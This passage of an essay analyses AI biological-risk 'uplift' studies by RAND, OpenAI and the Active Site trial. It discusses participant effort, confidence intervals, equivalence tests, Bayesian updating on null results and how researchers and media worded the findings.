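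In the review by Kaur and colleagues, 47 of the 88 studies that described their payments offered a bonus on top of base pay. The amounts were often small, such as $1 for taking part and up to another $1 for accurate forecasts. Those sums may suit a short online task, but we can infer little from them about what would keep someone working through repeated failures in a laboratory.

### What ethics boards and organisers can allow

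Ethics boards usually object to payments so large that they might lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. This limits how closely a bonus could imitate an attacker's motivation, particularly if participants are students for whom a few thousand dollars is a lot of money. A bonus for success can also encourage people to rush or hide an accident, so organisers of a laboratory trial would need to make safe conduct a condition of payment.

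Performance pay also gives the internet-only group a reason to cheat by using AI, whereas Zhang and colleagues regarded hourly pay as a safeguard against this. Supervised sessions and blocked websites reduce the risk, but they also stop motivated people from continuing to work at home, which is one way a bonus might have helped.

A study of pay and AI access could also teach several times as many people about creating biological threats as OpenAI's 2024 study did. Researchers could avoid much of this problem by using harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty, such as building an unfamiliar electronic device or growing a difficult plant from tissue. The results would show whether performance pay changes how much novices benefit from AI over weeks of practical work, though they would not measure biological risk. Organisers could then decide whether a biological version was worth running.

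## What a null result says about risk

To conclude from a null result that AI adds no risk of a biological attack, a reader has to accept five further claims:

1. The estimate is precise enough to exclude any benefit that would matter.
2. The participants worked about as hard as an attacker would.
3. The tasks cover the ways in which AI could help an attacker.
4. The models in the study resemble the ones people can use now.
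5. The average result holds for the rare people who could get the most out of AI.

The low-effort objection is a direct challenge to the claim about effort. It can also weaken the claim about precision, because idle participants and very low scores often make a benefit harder to detect. It has no bearing on the choice of tasks or models. It also does not address rare users, since a study would still report an average even if everybody worked as hard as possible.

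### The claims that effort does not affect

Paskov and colleagues sort the problems of uplift studies by whether they concern what a study measures, whether AI caused the difference, or whom the results apply to. They leave out a traditional fourth category, errors in statistical estimation, because the practitioners they interviewed talked about other problems. The claim about precision belongs in that fourth category, but it is the easiest of the five claims to check from published figures.

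Each of the best-known studies tested only part of an attacker's work. RAND tested planning and OpenAI tested access to information. The Active Site trial tested laboratory work, but Hong and colleagues point out that it supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one procedure. An attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not, and so would be less likely to succeed. But AI might help with some of those obstacles, and a study that removes them cannot detect that help.

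The claim about models goes out of date fastest. According to METR, companies launched four new frontier models during the Active Site trial. Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models of summer 2023 fell short of being able to plan an attack, so readers could not tell from their result how long it would hold.

A small average gain can be consistent with a large benefit to a few users. If AI takes a few people from certain failure to certain success and does nothing for anyone else, the average gain equals the share of people it helps. In the Active Site trial, the 95% confidence interval for the gain on the core sequence of tasks had an upper limit of 6.9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with an AI that did this for about 1 novice in 14. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

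Critics also disagree about which users matter most. One critic of the trial argues that people with some expertise will benefit from a better model before novices do, so a study of novices would give a late warning. Another commentator replied that if one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, there would be about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with doctorates in biology. The first critic answered that past attackers have included trained scientists. A study with more motivated novices would not resolve this disagreement.

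Expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. Uplift studies address only how often people succeed, so even a perfect estimate of uplift would not be an estimate of risk. If AI encouraged more people to try, the risk could rise without any uplift. Attempts have been rare so far. Mouton and colleagues cite a database that lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero.

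Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how risk would change if, in a later laboratory trial, 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters' median probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to roughly double the risk.

### How to read the limits of an interval

The median forecast for the Active Site trial's core sequence, 12% without AI and 27% with it, implied a gain of 15 percentage points, or a risk ratio of 2.25. Whether the trial ruled out such a gain depends on the scale. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. The interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, which excludes 15. (A cruder normal approximation puts the upper limit at about 6 points.)

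Both statements are true because the forecasters also overestimated the base rate. Multiplying a success rate by 2.25 adds 15 percentage points if the rate starts at 12%, but 5 if it starts at 4%. The trial's data are compatible with true rates of 4% without AI and 9% with it, but not with a 27% rate with AI, because the 95% interval for the AI-assisted group's success rate ends at about 13%.

The forecasters' risk ratio of 2.25 is only narrowly compatible with the trial's result. It is below the upper limit of 2.62, but the trial's main test was one-sided at the 5% level, and the corresponding upper limit is about 2.2, which excludes it. Whether the trial excludes the forecasters' ratio should therefore carry little weight, because it depends on the choice of statistical convention.

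The number 2.62 can also confuse readers because, by coincidence, it appears twice in the results. It is the upper limit of the interval for the core sequence and also the upper limit of an estimate for a typical laboratory task, which comes from a model that pools all five tasks. Hong and colleagues rely on the pooled model when they write that they have excluded average effects above 2.6-fold.

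The choice of scale also matters when readers apply these limits to attackers. For a determined person who would complete the core sequence 20% of the time without AI, adding 6.9 points gives 27%, while multiplying by 2.62 gives 52%.

### What an equivalence test adds

An equivalence test checks whether the data exclude the smallest gain that would matter, called the margin. The usual version also tests for equally large losses, but that test is unnecessary in a safety study. At the 5% level, the data exclude the margin if it lies above the upper end of a 90% confidence interval. For the Active Site trial, that upper end is about 5.4 percentage points, or a risk ratio of about 2.2.

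| Smallest gain that would matter | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | Yes |
| 10 percentage points | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | No, but only just |
| A 2.5-fold gain | Yes |
| A twofold gain | No |

Researchers need to choose the margin beforehand, because a reader who chooses it after seeing this table can get either answer. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to look for a benefit and did not report such a margin. OpenAI had already described the underlying problem in 2024, writing that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

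An equivalence test is more informative than a report of "no significant difference" because a small, noisy study will fail it. However, the test accounts only for imprecision, not for low effort by participants.

### How far a null result should move a belief

A null result should change a belief according to how much more likely it is if AI does nothing than if AI helps. Suppose that someone considers two possibilities equally likely before the Active Site trial: AI has no effect, or AI doubles the odds of success. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a null result has a 95% probability if AI has no effect. If AI doubles the odds, the trial has 36% power, so a null result has a 64% probability. After a null result, the probability that AI doubles the odds is:

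0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) = 40%

The belief falls only from 50% to 40%. If the trial had 90% power, the same calculation would give 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%.

Calling the result null leaves out how completions were split between the groups. Nine people completed the core sequence, and only four of them had AI. That split is about 0.42 times as probable if AI doubles the odds of completion as if AI has no effect. Using the split instead of only the null result lowers the probability that AI doubles the odds to about 30%.

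| Possibility compared with no effect | Power | Probability after a null result | Probability after the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the odds | 36% | 40% | 30% |
| AI triples the odds | 73% | 22% | 14% |

What readers should conclude from a null result also depends on what they believed beforehand, so two people can read the same trial correctly and still disagree. Someone who was 80% sure that AI doubled the odds should still be 73% sure after a null result from a trial with 36% power.

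The same calculation can include doubts about effort. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the participants tried so little that the trial would have missed any benefit AI offers to determined people. If they tried that little, a null result had a 95% probability whether or not AI offers that benefit. After a null result, the probability that AI doubles the odds for determined people is then 46% instead of 40%. In a trial with 90% power, the same doubt would raise the probability from 10% to 36%.

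The low-effort objection therefore matters most for large, precise studies. It makes little difference to the Active Site result, which would be weak evidence against a doubling of the odds even if every participant had tried hard. The objection also cannot raise the probability above the original 50%, because a trial that no participant took seriously should leave it unchanged.

Real forecasters did not change their estimates much either. Parry and colleagues questioned forecasters again after they had learned the results. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial may not explain the whole change, because the estimates included accidental releases and the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

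Even a modest remaining probability that AI helps attackers can justify precautions. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss if AI does help them, it is worth having whenever that probability is above 10%. A probability of 30% is well above that threshold. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argues in his article for METR that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

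### How researchers and commentators worded the results

Mouton and colleagues had the least data but made the strongest claim, that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. This is a claim about what the models could do, but the main comparison had only 12 plans and could not rule out a moderate benefit. The chat logs gave some additional support, since the researchers saw no critical information in them that gave the AI-assisted teams an advantage. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more carefully that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

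Others reported the result less cautiously. The title of Lizka's (2024) forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, presents the lack of a significant difference as "no effect", although the text says only that the experiment "suggests" this. DailyAI, a news site, found it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan. But the teams without AI failed too, so this shows that the task was hard, not that AI didn't help. The DailyAI article also quotes Mouton's warning that later models might close the knowledge gap.

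OpenAI also had a null result, but interpreted it in almost the opposite way. It wrote that GPT-4 may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and contrasted this with RAND's conclusion. This interpretation fits the data better, because the estimated gains were positive and the study was small. OpenAI's headline finding of "at most a mild uplift" is harder to defend, because a study that could detect only very large effects can't rule out an uplift that is more than mild.

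Walsh (2024) thought both organisations may have overstated their results, since neither tested whether anyone could create a biological threat. He added that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. This second point supports hidden uplift only in OpenAI's study, because RAND's AI-assisted teams scored slightly lower. The same difference in a much larger RAND study would have been evidence that the chatbots made plans worse.

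Hong and colleagues wrote that AI did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but was associated with a "modest performance benefit". That benefit comes from the cell-growing task, the intermediate steps and the pooled model; on the main outcome, the AI-assisted group was behind. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the effect on the average novice and reports "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means something like the forecasters' 15 points, but the range includes a doubling, which many people would call large.

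Righetti went further and said the trial suggests that the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from AI models' scores on biology tests. But he also wrote that the trial covers only one type of threat, and that trials may underestimate what models can do in real use, in which case they cannot be the only basis for judging risk. The result can justify lowering an estimate based on test scores alone, but it does not show that the risk is negligible.

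RAND has also published the opposite conclusion. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that three models from 2024 could already guide "motivated users" towards biological weapons, and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. As evidence, they cite conversations in which the models gave accurate technical guidance, and the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself to make explosives. Without an internet-only group for comparison, the conversations cannot show how much the models added to what users could find online.

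The Norwegian case supports the view that determination matters, since a committed person did difficult technical work that hired novices might have abandoned. It is weaker evidence for hidden uplift, because he did the work years before chatbots existed. Extreme motivation may make an attacker better at using AI, or it may make AI less necessary.

By August 2026, RAND had published a report that treats AI-enabled bioweapons as potentially catastrophic but manageable and sets out nine strategies for reducing the risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The report does not contradict the 2024 null result, which covered only attack planning and much older models.

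### Whether anyone can test for hidden uplift

If critics blame every null result on low effort, no uplift study can count against their claim that AI would help a determined attacker, because they would expect a null result whether or not AI is useful. If the claim fits every possible result, no result can support it either. This problem is serious in practice because a critic can reply that a terrorist would have tried harder, however much a study pays its participants.

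Objections to a study's participants or their pay should apply equally to null and positive results. Anyone who dismisses null results because of hourly pay should also ask whether hourly pay inflated the large benefit that Zhang and colleagues found. Likewise, defenders of null results cannot accept a failure to find uplift among ordinary participants and then reject a positive finding because the participants were ordinary.

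Still, low effort is a testable explanation when critics state it precisely. For example, an experiment that varies both pay and access to AI could contradict the claim that performance pay would have increased uplift in a particular trial. The explanation becomes untestable when critics will not name any result that would change their minds, or when they answer each failed prediction by saying that the incentive was still too weak.

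Researchers can weaken the objection that attackers would be more motivated than participants by testing several levels of incentive. Suppose uplift is the same under flat pay, a moderate bonus and a large bonus, and records confirm that the bonuses made people work harder. An attacker might still be different, but a critic would need a reason to expect uplift to jump at an untested level of motivation.

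### The evidence a critic should produce

A critic who blames low effort for a particular null result should produce evidence for each of the following:

- **Participants did less than they could have.** The evidence should come from records of hours, attempts or unfinished work in that study. The method of payment is not enough.
- **More effort would have raised their scores.** Random assignment to stronger incentives would be better evidence than a link between activity and success.
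- **More effort would have increased uplift.** The critic needs evidence that the gap between the groups grows with effort, or that a more sensitive measure reveals a gap that low scores had hidden.
- **The change would have been large enough to matter.** A small distortion cannot turn a negligible benefit into a dangerous one.

OpenAI's study provides good evidence on the first point, since most participants stopped early, but little on the others. The Active Site trial's records are evidence against widespread idleness. Results on its intermediate steps suggest that the main outcome missed some benefit from AI, but they do not show that effort was the reason.

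If the same share of each arm makes no attempt, the absolute difference in success rates shrinks by that share, and the risk ratio does not change. For a true gain of 15 percentage points to shrink to the Active Site trial's upper limit of 6.9, 54% of participants would have to make no attempt. Only 16% fell short on attendance. Even if none of those people tried, about 45% of the regular attenders would also have to make no attempt in eight weeks.

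A critic could avoid this arithmetic by arguing that AI helps more when participants put in more effort. That argument needs evidence, and the trial's data on AI use were too uncertain to support it or rule it out.
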